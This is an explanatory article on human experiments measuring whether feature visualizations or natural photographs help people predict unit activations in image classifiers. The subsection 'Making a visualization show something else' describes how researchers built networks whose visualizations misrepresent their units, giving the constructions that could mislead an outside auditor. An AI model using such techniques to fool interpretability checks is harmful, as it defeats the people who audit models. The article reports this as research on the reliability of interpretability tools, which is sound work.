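# Human experiments on the interpretability of units in vision models

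## How can one test whether a person understands a unit in a vision model?

An image-recognition network takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as "goldfinch" or "minivan". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, finds the rules that lead from the pixels to the label, by adjusting millions of numbers until most of the labels are right. The finished network is very hard to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand it, often by studying its smallest working parts, called units, one at a time. To show that they understand a unit, they have often offered a picture and a sentence about what the picture seems to show.

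Since 2020, researchers have also run controlled experiments on people. They show a participant pictures that explain a unit, then new pictures, and count how often the participant correctly predicts how the unit will respond to them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network), ran the first experiment of this kind on units in the middle of a network.

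### Units and activations

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each layer contains many small filters. A filter slides over the output of the layer below and computes, at every position, one number for how well the patch there matches the filter's pattern. Near the input that pattern may be an edge at a certain angle; many layers up it may be a dog's head. The grid of numbers that one filter produces is a channel. Experimenters want a single number per image, so they average over the grid:

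a(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ A_ij(x)

Here x is the image, H and W are the height and width of the grid, and A_ij(x) is the value in row i and column j. The channel is the unit, and the average a(x) is its activation. In vision transformers, a newer family of models that does not use sliding filters, a unit is one neuron in a different kind of layer.

Most of the early work concerns GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, an image classifier from 2014 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) count roughly seven thousand units in the network. Many networks set negative values to zero after each layer, but Borowski and colleagues read the activations before that step, so images that strongly lower a unit's activation are informative as well as images that strongly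 raise it.

### Natural exemplars and feature visualizations

The simpler way to explain a unit is with real photographs. A researcher runs a large collection through the network and ranks the images by the unit's activation. The images at the top and bottom of the ranking are the unit's natural exemplars. They are easy to find, and they are the kind of input the network receives in use. But features often occur together in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, and a viewer could not easily tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky in the background.

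Feature visualization is an attempt to get around this by computing an image from scratch. The standard method comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). It starts with random noise. Because the network's output changes smoothly with its input, a computer can work out how much a slight increase in each pixel's value would raise or lower the unit's activation. Together, these numbers are the gradient. The computer moves the image a little in the direction of the gradient, x ← x + η · ∇a(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size, then repeats the process with the new image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image and a refined version of this update rule.

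In this bare form the method fails because the image fills with fine, meaningless static that activates the unit very strongly but never occurs in a real photograph. Researchers have tried many remedies. Some penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image a little at each step, which suppresses the static but also genuine edges. Others disturb the image before every step. The 2017 recipe shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. The recipe also adjusts the image as a sum of waves, with the colors statistically separated, instead of pixel by pixel, which makes smooth shapes develop faster. The three researchers were not sure whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it toward nicer-looking results.

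One image may show only one side of what a unit responds to, so the recipe can produce several at once and reward them for being different. For each image the computer records, in a table G, how strongly each pair of channels in the layer is active at the same places. It then adds a diversity term to the quantity it maximizes:

D = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

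The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same pattern, so similar images lower the score. Penalizing similarity can greatly change what a unit appears to detect. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single visualization suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes and suggested fur texture. The photographs supported this second reading, since one showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet work poorly on other networks. For each unit, they searched for the strongest diversity term at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph did.

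Synthetic images are appealing because they should separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. Photographs of birds often include sky because birds fly, but ideally a synthetic image would include sky only if it raised the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* warns that optimizing for diverse images can make unrelated objects appear, such as eyes. Every method of reducing noise also involves a human decision about how the image should look.

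### Why pictures did not settle the matter

Some researchers drew strong conclusions from such images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the features inside a network "can be rigorously studied and understood". They called the claim speculative, but reported that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed the typical one is understandable. Their best case was units that detect curves, for which they had much more evidence than images. They tested these units on artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until the response faded, and replaced the network's learned weights with weights they had set by hand, which is more work than researchers can do for most units.

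Borowski and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who had already asked in 2015 whether the legible visualizations in publications represent the rest of the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert partly addressed this concern by publishing visualizations of every channel in GoogLeNet, but that doesn't show whether people can understand them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made a broader criticism in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that a striking image gives viewers a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful to the network. They repeated an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. The computed "best" image for this neuron may be a plain gray square, because flat gray is the average of all static, but the square looks like none of the images the neuron responds to in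 practice. Leavitt and Morcos also discussed a related method, heat maps that mark the pixels behind a network's decision. In one user study the maps did not improve people's predictions of the network's answers, and in another they helped only weakly. The obstacles to progress they listed included the habit of offering explanations to humans without running controlled experiments on humans.

Olah and colleagues had a different test in mind. They wanted interpretability to work like a natural science, where a researcher who understands a small part of a network should be able to predict what changes when someone edits its weights. This is a good, demanding standard, but it tests the researcher's own account of the network. Testing whether other people can gain that understanding from a picture requires an experiment with human participants.

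### Understanding as prediction

The idea behind the experiments comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most evaluation of explanations rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they described several tasks that could replace it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output. The correct answer is the model's output, even when the model is wrong, so if a network labels a husky "wolf", the person should answer "wolf". In another task, people see two explanations and choose the better one. This task is easier to run, but it measures which explanation people like, and that may well be the misleading one.

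Earlier studies had used forward simulation for a model's final decisions. Borowski and colleagues applied it to units by asking participants which of two images activates a unit more. They did not ask participants to predict the activation itself, because it is a number on a scale that means nothing to people. Psychologists call this kind of comparison a two-alternative forced choice. Participants must pick one of the two images, so guessing gives 50% correct.

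### One trial, start to finish

In an invented example, a unit responds to feathers. On the right of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, including an owl, a parrot's wing, a peacock and a feather boa. On the left, they see nine that activate it very weakly, including a tiled floor and a car dashboard. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. The upper one shows a pheasant in long grass, and the lower one shows a row of mailboxes.

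The participant compares the two sides, notices the layered plumage on the right, and chooses the pheasant. Each query image has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 next to it, ranging from "not confident" to "very confident". The participant clicks the 3 beside the pheasant, which records both the choice and the confidence. The computer also stores the reaction time. A green frame then appears around the pheasant to show that the answer was right.

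Participants do not need to know what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program. Zimmermann and colleagues asked only which set of reference images fits the query image better, and did not hint that participants should look at colors or shapes. Both teams began with practice trials and later mixed in a few trials with obvious answers to catch inattentive participants.

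In a second version of the trial, the eighteen reference images are feature visualizations, nine that increase the unit's activation and nine that decrease it. The query images are photographs in both versions, because the aim is to explain how units behave on natural input.

A single pair of query images could by chance make a hard unit look easy, so experimenters vary the images. Zimmermann and colleagues prepared twenty trials per unit. They took the 180 photographs that activated the unit most, split them by rank into nine groups of twenty, and gave each trial one photograph from every group, so that all trials had equally strong reference images. They used the next twenty photographs in the ranking as the strongly activating query images, and chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. They used ten of the twenty trials and had three people answer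 each, for a total of 30 answers per unit.

### From answers to a score

A unit's interpretability score is the share of participants' answers that are correct. If 24 of the 30 answers for the feather unit are correct, its score is 24/30 = 0.80. A model's score is the average score of the units the experimenters sampled from it.

Any such score should be compared with 0.50, the average score from guessing. Someone who guesses in 30 trials will get 24 or more right only about 7 times in 10,000, so participants who reach 0.80 have almost certainly learned something from the reference images. It is harder to say how much they learned. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 0.80 corresponds to k = 0.60. This is only a rough estimate because real participants have hunches of varying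 strength, but it shows how much luck can contribute to a score. A correct choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it, since someone who believes that the unit responds to birds will pick the pheasant too.

In the experiment of 2020, participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars and in 82% with feature visualizations.

### Units with several meanings

The feather unit is a convenient example because it responds to one thing. Many real units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no visual property. In a trial, this unit's reference images may include both cats and cars, and the participant has to work out that the unit responds to either.

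The leading hypothesis for why training produces such units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Olah and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that detects cars, and found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. This saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

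If superposition is right, single units are often the wrong thing to explain, and a suitable combination of them might be clearer. A dictionary element is a learned, fixed set of weights over the units of a layer, meant to correspond to one visual pattern. Researchers commonly find such elements with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to approximate a layer's activations h as a weighted sum of elements, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with only a few nonzero coefficients f for any one image. There are usually many more elements than units, so cars and cats can each have their own element. Like a unit's activation, an element's coefficient is one number per image, so experimenters can rank photographs by it and test the element in the same forced-choice trial.

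## Do feature visualizations help people predict activations more than natural images do?

Borowski and colleagues tested how useful feature visualizations are, using natural exemplars as a simple baseline. To their surprise, the natural exemplars were more helpful for predicting activations. Their advantage was ten percentage points in the first experiment and nineteen in the second, under what looks like the same condition. Borowski and colleagues posted the study in October 2020 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2021.

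### Two experiments designed for high scores

The team wanted participants to do as well as possible so that their scores approximated an upper limit on how much the pictures can help. They took the two query images from opposite extremes of each unit's activation range, set no time limit and gave feedback after every trial. Participants sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest, 60 centimeters from the screen.

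The team also wanted a result about GoogLeNet in general. They studied a stack of nine modules in the network, each of which processes its input in four parallel branches. Three branches differ in the size of their filters, and the fourth pools neighboring values. For Experiment I, the team drew one unit at random from every branch of every module, 36 in all. They also hand-picked one unit from each module's pooling branch, choosing units whose visualizations looked especially clear. Most of these nine came from a selection that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published.

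Ten people took part in Experiment I, all familiar with convolutional networks. Each saw all 45 units with synthetic references, with natural references and with no references, which gave 450 answers per condition. The query images for each unit changed between conditions, so participants could not reuse an answer they remembered.

For each unit, the team ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation and divided those at both ends of the ranking into 20 sets, so that different participants saw different photographs. They meant to take both query images from the most extreme photographs, but because of a programming error the strongly activating one always came from ranks 91 to 110. This probably did little harm, since rank 110 is still in the top 0.25%. The weakly activating query image came from the 20 photographs with the lowest activations.

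Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people. Its 80 units were all drawn at random from every second module. The team dropped the condition without reference images and compared four ways of presenting them: one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Each participant completed 20 trials for every combination of presentation and image type, or 160 in all.

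Participants seem to have paid attention. In some trials, one query image was a copy of a reference image, which made the answer obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II.

### Accuracy, confidence and speed

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural references. The margins are two standard errors of the participants' average scores, a common measure of how much an average would vary with different participants. Without references, participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so nearly all of their accuracy above 50% came from the references.

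Feature visualizations help people considerably, but participants made more than twice as many errors with them as with natural images (18 in 100 trials compared with 8). When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images and reported high confidence much more often. The difference in speed rules out the possibility that participants did better with natural images because they studied them for longer.

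Natural images helped more than synthetic ones in most layers and most branches. With synthetic images, the team found no trend toward lower layers being easier than higher ones, though they had expected one because units in lower layers respond to simpler patterns. Only the lowest and highest modules seemed slightly harder than the rest, with both natural and synthetic images.

For one unit in the lowest module, for example, the photographs clearly contrasted horizontal stripes with vertical ones, while the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the diversity term and settings not adjusted for individual layers contributed to this.

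### Experts and hand-picked units

The team expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference in Experiment II (p = .44). Both groups did better with natural images than with feature visualizations. With only 10 experts and 13 lay people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for experts, but it would have been small compared with the advantage of natural images.

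Experience with feature visualizations did not help consistently either. Experts with more experience were less accurate with synthetic images in Experiment I but more accurate in Experiment II. Both trends are weak evidence because some of the subgroups contained only one person. Computational neuroscientists and computer-vision researchers had very similar scores. The team had wondered whether the neuroscientists would do better, since many of them know similar images from research on animal brains.

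The hand-picked units help test Kriegeskorte's worry that published visualizations are unrepresentative. Participants did slightly better on these units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = .18) or natural references (p = .59). A test that combined both kinds of reference found a small effect (p = .035). Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking is a minor issue. That is reasonable for this task, though nine units are few to support a conclusion about the whole literature. Participants did better with natural references even on the hand-picked units, where feature visualization should be most helpful.

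### The number and kind of reference images

When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73 ± 4% with a natural image and 64 ± 5% with a synthetic one. When they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 ± 3% with natural images and 72 ± 4% with synthetic ones. The additional images raised scores by 18 points in the natural condition but only 8 in the synthetic one. Participants scored higher with natural images in all four presentations.

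Extra photographs presumably help because they narrow down which of the things in the first one matters to the unit. A synthetic image is supposed to isolate the feature from the start, but a single one was less useful than a single photograph. This is evidence against the idea that further synthetic images add less because the first has already isolated the feature.

Participants can also find the right answer by using the weakly activating images to learn what a unit does not respond to. After Experiment I, a few participants said that comparing the two sets of references had been crucial, because whenever they could recognize the weakly activating query image, they chose the other one. This comment prompted the team to vary the presentation in Experiment II.

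In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately people can choose by elimination alone. They kept the weakly activating photographs and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for one network and 53.6% for another. Elimination therefore explains some of the accuracy in this kind of task, but far from all of the 91%. It may also favor natural references, since a weakly activating query image is easier to match to other photographs than to synthetic patterns.

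### Why the synthetic score fell from 82% to 72%

Both experiments included a condition with nine strongly and nine weakly activating synthetic images. Participants scored 82% with these images in Experiment I and 72% in Experiment II, while scores with natural images were nearly the same in both (92% and 91%). Borowski and colleagues present the second result as a replication of the first. They do not explain the drop with synthetic images, either in the article or in its appendix.

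The experiments differed in several ways, and some arithmetic shows how little most of them can explain:

- Only Experiment I included hand-picked units, which made up 9 of its 45. Even if participants had answered every trial on those nine correctly, the random units would still have averaged 77.5%.
- The lowest and highest modules, which were slightly harder, supplied 22% of the units in Experiment I and 40% in Experiment II. To cost ten points, they would have to be more than 50 points harder than the other modules.
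- Only Experiment II included lay people, but they did about as well as the experts.
- Participants in Experiment II had 20 trials in this condition instead of 45, and so less time to get used to it. On the other hand, they saw 80 trials with synthetic images overall, with feedback on each.

The difference between the experiments may have several small causes, and one may be chance in the choice of units. Twenty of the 80 units in Experiment II had also been in Experiment I, but the other 60 were new and may have had less helpful visualizations. The published margins of error would not show this, because they reflect differences between people, not between units. Tired or careless participants are an unlikely explanation, because the results changed for synthetic images but barely changed for natural ones.

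A later result suggests that the lower score is more typical. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online, and participants scored 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones. Participants did better with natural images in all three experiments, by 10 points in one and 19 in the other two. The 82% in the earlier paper's abstract probably overstates how well people do with feature visualizations.

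### What participants found intuitive and what they found hard

Before the main trials, participants saw the synthetic and natural images for three units and rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained the natural ones, on a slider from −100 to +100. The units came from the hand-picked selection, so the ratings should have been favorable, but the averages were close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely. In Experiment II, participants rated the images again at the end, and the average had risen significantly for only one of the three units.

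In interviews, participants said some synthetic images made sense immediately while others matched no concept they knew. A few found them exhausting to interpret. Four said their gut feeling was more reliable than longer thought. Participants looked for cues such as colors, edges, repeated patterns, line directions and small objects, and most changed their strategy during the experiment. Lay participants in particular said the feedback helped them find new strategies.

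The team also looked at individual units. The easy ones, which all ten participants in Experiment I got right with both kinds of reference, seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. For example, their strongly and weakly activating images contrasted dogs with humans, or round things with angular ones.

The hard units were hard for more varied reasons. In some cases the reference images looked too different from one another to suggest a theme. Other units seemed to respond to something very small, such as an eye, or to something that is not a human concept. The references could also give conflicting cues. For one unit, the strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colors, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and shapes like limbs. The correct query image was a frog, which fits both descriptions. Eight of ten participants still chose correctly with synthetic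 references. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and do not know how participants did it.

The two hardest cases were each hard with only one kind of reference image. For one unit, four of ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with natural images. For the other unit, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers are too few to say much about a single unit, since ten guesses would include four or fewer correct answers 38% of the time. But if the pattern is real, feature visualizations explain some units better than natural images do, which the average doesn't show.

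### Would better synthetic images change the result?

Borowski and colleagues tested one visualization method, from 2017, with its published settings, and left open whether other methods would do better. They also noted that many refinements to such methods aim to give synthetic images a more natural structure, so one might ask whether natural images are enough.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further in that direction by matching a synthetic image's activations to those of real photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. The method first takes patches of real photographs that strongly activate the unit. For each channel in several earlier layers, it records the activations at all positions in these patches and sorts them by size. It then changes the synthetic image to reduce the average squared difference between the image's own sorted activations and the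 recorded ones. This discourages the repetition common in older visualizations, because an image filled with dog eyes produces far more high activations than a real photograph would.

Matching real images this closely could also copy their backgrounds, such as the grass behind a bird whose beak activates the unit. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. In their tests, which included a user study, the images were easier to understand than those of earlier synthetic methods. This doesn't show that the new images would help people more than photographs do in the forced-choice task. The method also needs natural exemplars, so its users already have a simpler explanation of the unit.

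### Do natural references have an unfair advantage?

The main objection to the experiments is that the choice of query images may favor natural references. The correct query image and the natural references are all photographs from near the top of the unit's ranking, so they may share the feature that activates the unit and also the background or type of scene that usually comes with it. A synthetic image ideally contains only the feature, and in an unfamiliar style. Borowski and colleagues explain on the project's web page that the task comes down to asking which query image is more similar to the strongly activating references.

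Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that natural query images are the right test because people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of feature visualization often consider it a strength that the synthetic images don't have to look natural, because this should allow the method to capture more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, people who see the synthetic images should be better at predicting how the unit responds to photographs.

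This reply is convincing for a practical question. A researcher who wants to help people predict a unit's response to photographs should show them photographs. If people struggle to apply what they see in a synthetic image to a photograph, that is a disadvantage of synthetic images, and it should count in the experiment.

The reply gives less support to the idea that natural images help people understand the unit better. Suppose that a unit responds to feathers and that most of its top photographs show birds against the sky. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to sky will often choose correctly, because the query image probably shows a bird against the sky too. The task doesn't require participants to separate features that occur together, and confusing them may even help. A participant who correctly learned "feathers" from synthetic images gets no extra credit for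 being precise.

However, participants were probably not just matching object categories. In their 2021 follow-up, which used 18 of the same units, Zimmermann and colleagues counted how often the natural references had the same ImageNet label as the query image, and found little overlap. Participants could still have matched backgrounds or textures, which photographs with different labels can share.

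The reply is about natural inputs in general, but the query images came from the two extremes of each unit's activation range, and nearly all photographs fall in between. The team acknowledged that their results might not hold for less extreme images and planned to test pairs with more similar activations.

It is also hard to compare the two kinds of reference image fairly, because the synthetic images activated units roughly ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. The team tried stopping the optimization once a synthetic image reached the activation of a typical natural exemplar. The resulting images had little contrast, hardly resembled anything meaningful and looked no more like photographs than the fully optimized ones.

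A better test would use query images that share the same scene and differ only in whether the important part is visible. In response to comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group built such a test, in which both query images are copies of a single photograph with a different patch covered. Zimmermann and colleagues found that natural images no longer had an advantage in this task. People did about equally well with synthetic references, although advocates of feature visualizations would have predicted that they do better with them.

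## Do feature visualizations show people what causes a unit to respond?

Synthetic images have been defended as a way to show what causes a unit to respond, as well as a way to help people predict its activations. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed that optimizing an image "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They arranged methods by how much they constrain the image. Methods that constrain it less carry a lower risk of misleading correlations, but their images have a weaker connection to real use. Dataset photographs are the most constrained and carry the highest risk.

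Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response changes when the image changes. So in a 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants to judge how hiding part of a photograph affected a unit's response.

### The occlusion experiment

For each trial, the team took one of the 20 photographs that most activated a GoogLeNet unit. They covered part of it with a square of 90 × 90 pixels, 40% as long on each side as the photograph, filled with the average color of the pixels underneath. A computer tried every position for the square and kept the two copies with the highest and lowest remaining activation. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

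Both copies show the same scene, so participants can no longer find the answer from a general resemblance to the reference images. In the feather example, the pheasant's wing might be covered in one copy and a patch of grass in the other. A participant who thinks the unit responds to grass will choose the wrong copy, but could still have chosen the right photograph in the earlier task.

A gray or brown square could also make a photograph so strange that the network processes it abnormally. To check for this, the team compared the network's five most likely labels before and after adding the square. The two sets of labels overlapped for 97.8% of the images.

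Participants saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine natural exemplars
- five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations
- nine natural exemplars, blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no references at all

All the references strongly activated their units. The team tested 18 units, two from each of the network's nine modules, with ten photographs per unit. They recruited 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The main analysis covers 50 workers per condition who passed five checks set in advance, including trials with obvious answers and a minimum time for reading the instructions. Two of the researchers also answered every trial in every condition, to estimate how well people could do if they were engaged and fully understood the task.

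Crowd workers chose correctly in 60 ± 3% of trials without references, 67 ± 4% with feature visualizations (the abstract gives 68%), and 66% or 67% with the other kinds of reference. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The two researchers scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness or confusion among the workers can't explain much of the result.

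These gains are small. If participants either know the answer or guess, a score of 60% means they know it in 20% of trials, and 67% means they know it in 34%. On this rough estimate, seeing nine images chosen to explain the unit helped people know the answer in about one more trial in seven.

### How people reached 60% without an explanation

Participants without references knew nothing about the unit, but they could still look at the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well several simple strategies would do. Choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object would be correct 63% of the time, and so would choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Participants who had references scored only about four points higher.

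The strategy based on the main object may do even better than 63%. Three of the researchers labeled the main object in each trial, but they found no clear one in 58 of the 180 trials, and the team filled in random choices for those. The 63% is the average of the three labelers' separate scores. When the team combined their labels by majority vote, the strategy reached 70 ± 2%, more than crowd workers averaged with any kind of reference. Single participants did not have the advantage of combining three people's judgments. Even so, a person can apparently do well on this task by assuming that the network responds to whatever the photograph is mainly about, which is a sensible assumption for a network trained to name objects.

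The participants' answers suggest that many of them did something similar. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of trials in which two people give the same answer, and e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest kappa in this experiment was 0.40. If both answers are equally common, e is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.40 means that two people agree in 70% of trials. Participants' choices agreed most with a strategy that used a model of human eye movements to choose the copy whose hidden area was less likely to attract attention.

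Participants who saw feature visualizations agreed with one another less than those who saw unaltered photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people draw more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar to them. If so, two people who look at the same feature visualizations may often form different ideas about the unit, even though participants are as accurate on average with feature visualizations as with photographs.

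### Easy units and hard units

The choice of unit and photograph affected scores more than the kind of reference did. Participants did very well on a few units, such as one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. On most units they scored close to the average or just above chance, and on one they scored clearly below chance. A unit that was hard with synthetic references was usually hard with natural ones too.

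Some of this variation comes from the task itself. The team measured how much the two copies differed as a share of the activation of the uncovered photograph:

difference = (a_high − a_low) / a_original

Participants tended to do better when this difference was larger, especially for units from the pooling branches. The difference varied widely, although all the photographs came from the very top of each unit's ranking. It might be small, for example, if a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole image, because hiding any one square leaves most of the texture visible. Even a participant who understood such a unit perfectly could find the choice difficult.

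This makes the equal scores harder to interpret. They could mean that people learn as much about causes from synthetic images as from natural ones, or that the task is too coarse to reveal a difference. The team acknowledged that using a square of fixed size limited how precisely they could cover the part that matters. The results for the blurred photographs also suggest a limit in the task, because these references showed participants which part of each photograph was important, yet helped no more than ordinary photographs. Participants may have struggled mainly to apply an idea about the unit to the two copies, rather than to form the idea. The margins of error also allow for a real difference of about five points in either direction.

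Still, advocates of feature visualization had reason to expect a clear advantage here, and the experiment found none. The score with photographs was about 17 points lower than in the team's online repeat of the earlier task, while the score with synthetic images was about the same. This fits the suspicion that resemblance between whole scenes had helped people who saw photographs in the earlier task, and it helps explain why photographs did so well there. The comparison is loose, however, because the earlier task also included weakly activating references, and people who saw no references scored only about 50% in it.

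### Does a newer kind of synthetic image help more?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the 2017 recipe on a network from 2014. On many newer networks, the recipe produces images that people can barely interpret. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to excess fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples, and each wave has a magnitude, or strength. When they applied the recipe to a vision transformer, the fine waves in the resulting images had far larger magnitudes than those in photographs.

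Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)) ) ) ]

In this formula, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random disturbance, a is the unit's activation, and E is the average over many disturbances. MACO optimizes only the phases because research on human vision found that people recognize objects mainly from phase. It needs only two kinds of disturbance, cropping and added noise. It can also produce a transparency mask that fades out the parts of the image that the optimization hardly changed.

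Fel and colleagues then ran their own occlusion experiment with 174 participants, after excluding 17 others who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, images made with the 2017 recipe, or no references. All participants answered 57 trials, covering three networks and 19 output-layer units. Each unit stands for one of the labels the network can give, such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot".

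The team changed how they placed the squares after a pilot with 42 people. The pilot followed the 2021 procedure, and participants without references chose correctly 83% of the time. The square that left the activation highest often lay on the background, so participants could see without references that the other copy had lost the important part. In the main experiment, the team moved this square onto a different object or another part of the same object.

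The results are differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The last column converts each difference into accuracy for an imagined participant who would score 60% without references.

| References | Log-odds compared with no references | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy instead of 60% |
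|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask | +0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |
| MACO with mask | +0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 2017 recipe | +0.26 (not significant) | 1.3 | 66% |

Both versions of MACO helped significantly more than the 2017 recipe and more than no references. The mask, which should direct attention to the important parts, brought no significant benefit. Fel and colleagues concluded that the 2017 recipe doesn't help people understand deeper networks. But the recipe's estimated effect, derived from their other figures, is close to the rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 experiment. The two studies may well have measured the same small benefit, which was statistically significant in only one.

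MACO is an improvement, and researchers were still using its images as explanations in 2026. However, its experiment does not establish that synthetic images reveal causes better than natural exemplars do, because no participant saw any natural exemplars. The choice of units also made the task easier. An output unit for broccoli should respond to broccoli, so a participant only has to recognize broccoli in the synthetic image and choose the copy where more of it is visible. For a unit in the middle of a network, nobody knows the right description in advance. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people could recognize what the images depicted.

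Fel and colleagues cautioned that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that an image may have to differ statistically from photographs to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant. In their measurements, leaving out the mask, the cropping and the noise made the images activate the output units more than twice as strongly but look less like real members of the class.

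Görgün and colleagues' method, which matches a synthetic image's activations to those of real photographs, raises the same issue. In their main study, 58 participants rated its images much higher than MACO's. For units inside the network, participants rated how closely the synthetic images matched photographs that activated the unit, which favors a method designed to imitate such photographs. Görgün and colleagues also ran a forced-choice study modeled on the earlier experiments, and their method did best among the synthetic methods.

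### Making a visualization show something else

These experiments test what people learn from a feature visualization, and assume that it faithfully represents the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks in which the visualizations were unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

Their first construction makes use of the fact that synthetic images are easy to recognize. The team trained a small detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization, including the unfinished images that appear during optimization. It was right 99.49% of the time on new images. They then took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and combined them into a new unit A:

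B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and the new unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and B equals D. A researcher who visualizes the new unit will therefore get an image of a donut, even though the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make a visualization show the Mona Lisa.

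A second construction needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so this construction adds units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range found in photographs. The added units don't affect how the network processes photographs, but they determine the visualizations that optimization produces. In one layer of ResNet-50, another widely used image classifier, all 512 visualizations became nearly identical while the network's accuracy stayed exactly the same.

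Someone has to build such a network on purpose. This matters if a company gives a model to an outside auditor who relies on feature visualizations, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces misleading images. Natural exemplars can also be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues explain how to adapt their second construction to change a unit's top photographs, and they cite other researchers who had already manipulated natural exemplars.

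### Different paths through an ordinary network

For evidence about ordinary networks, the team examined how an unmodified GoogLeNet processes synthetic images and photographs. If a synthetic image for the label "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

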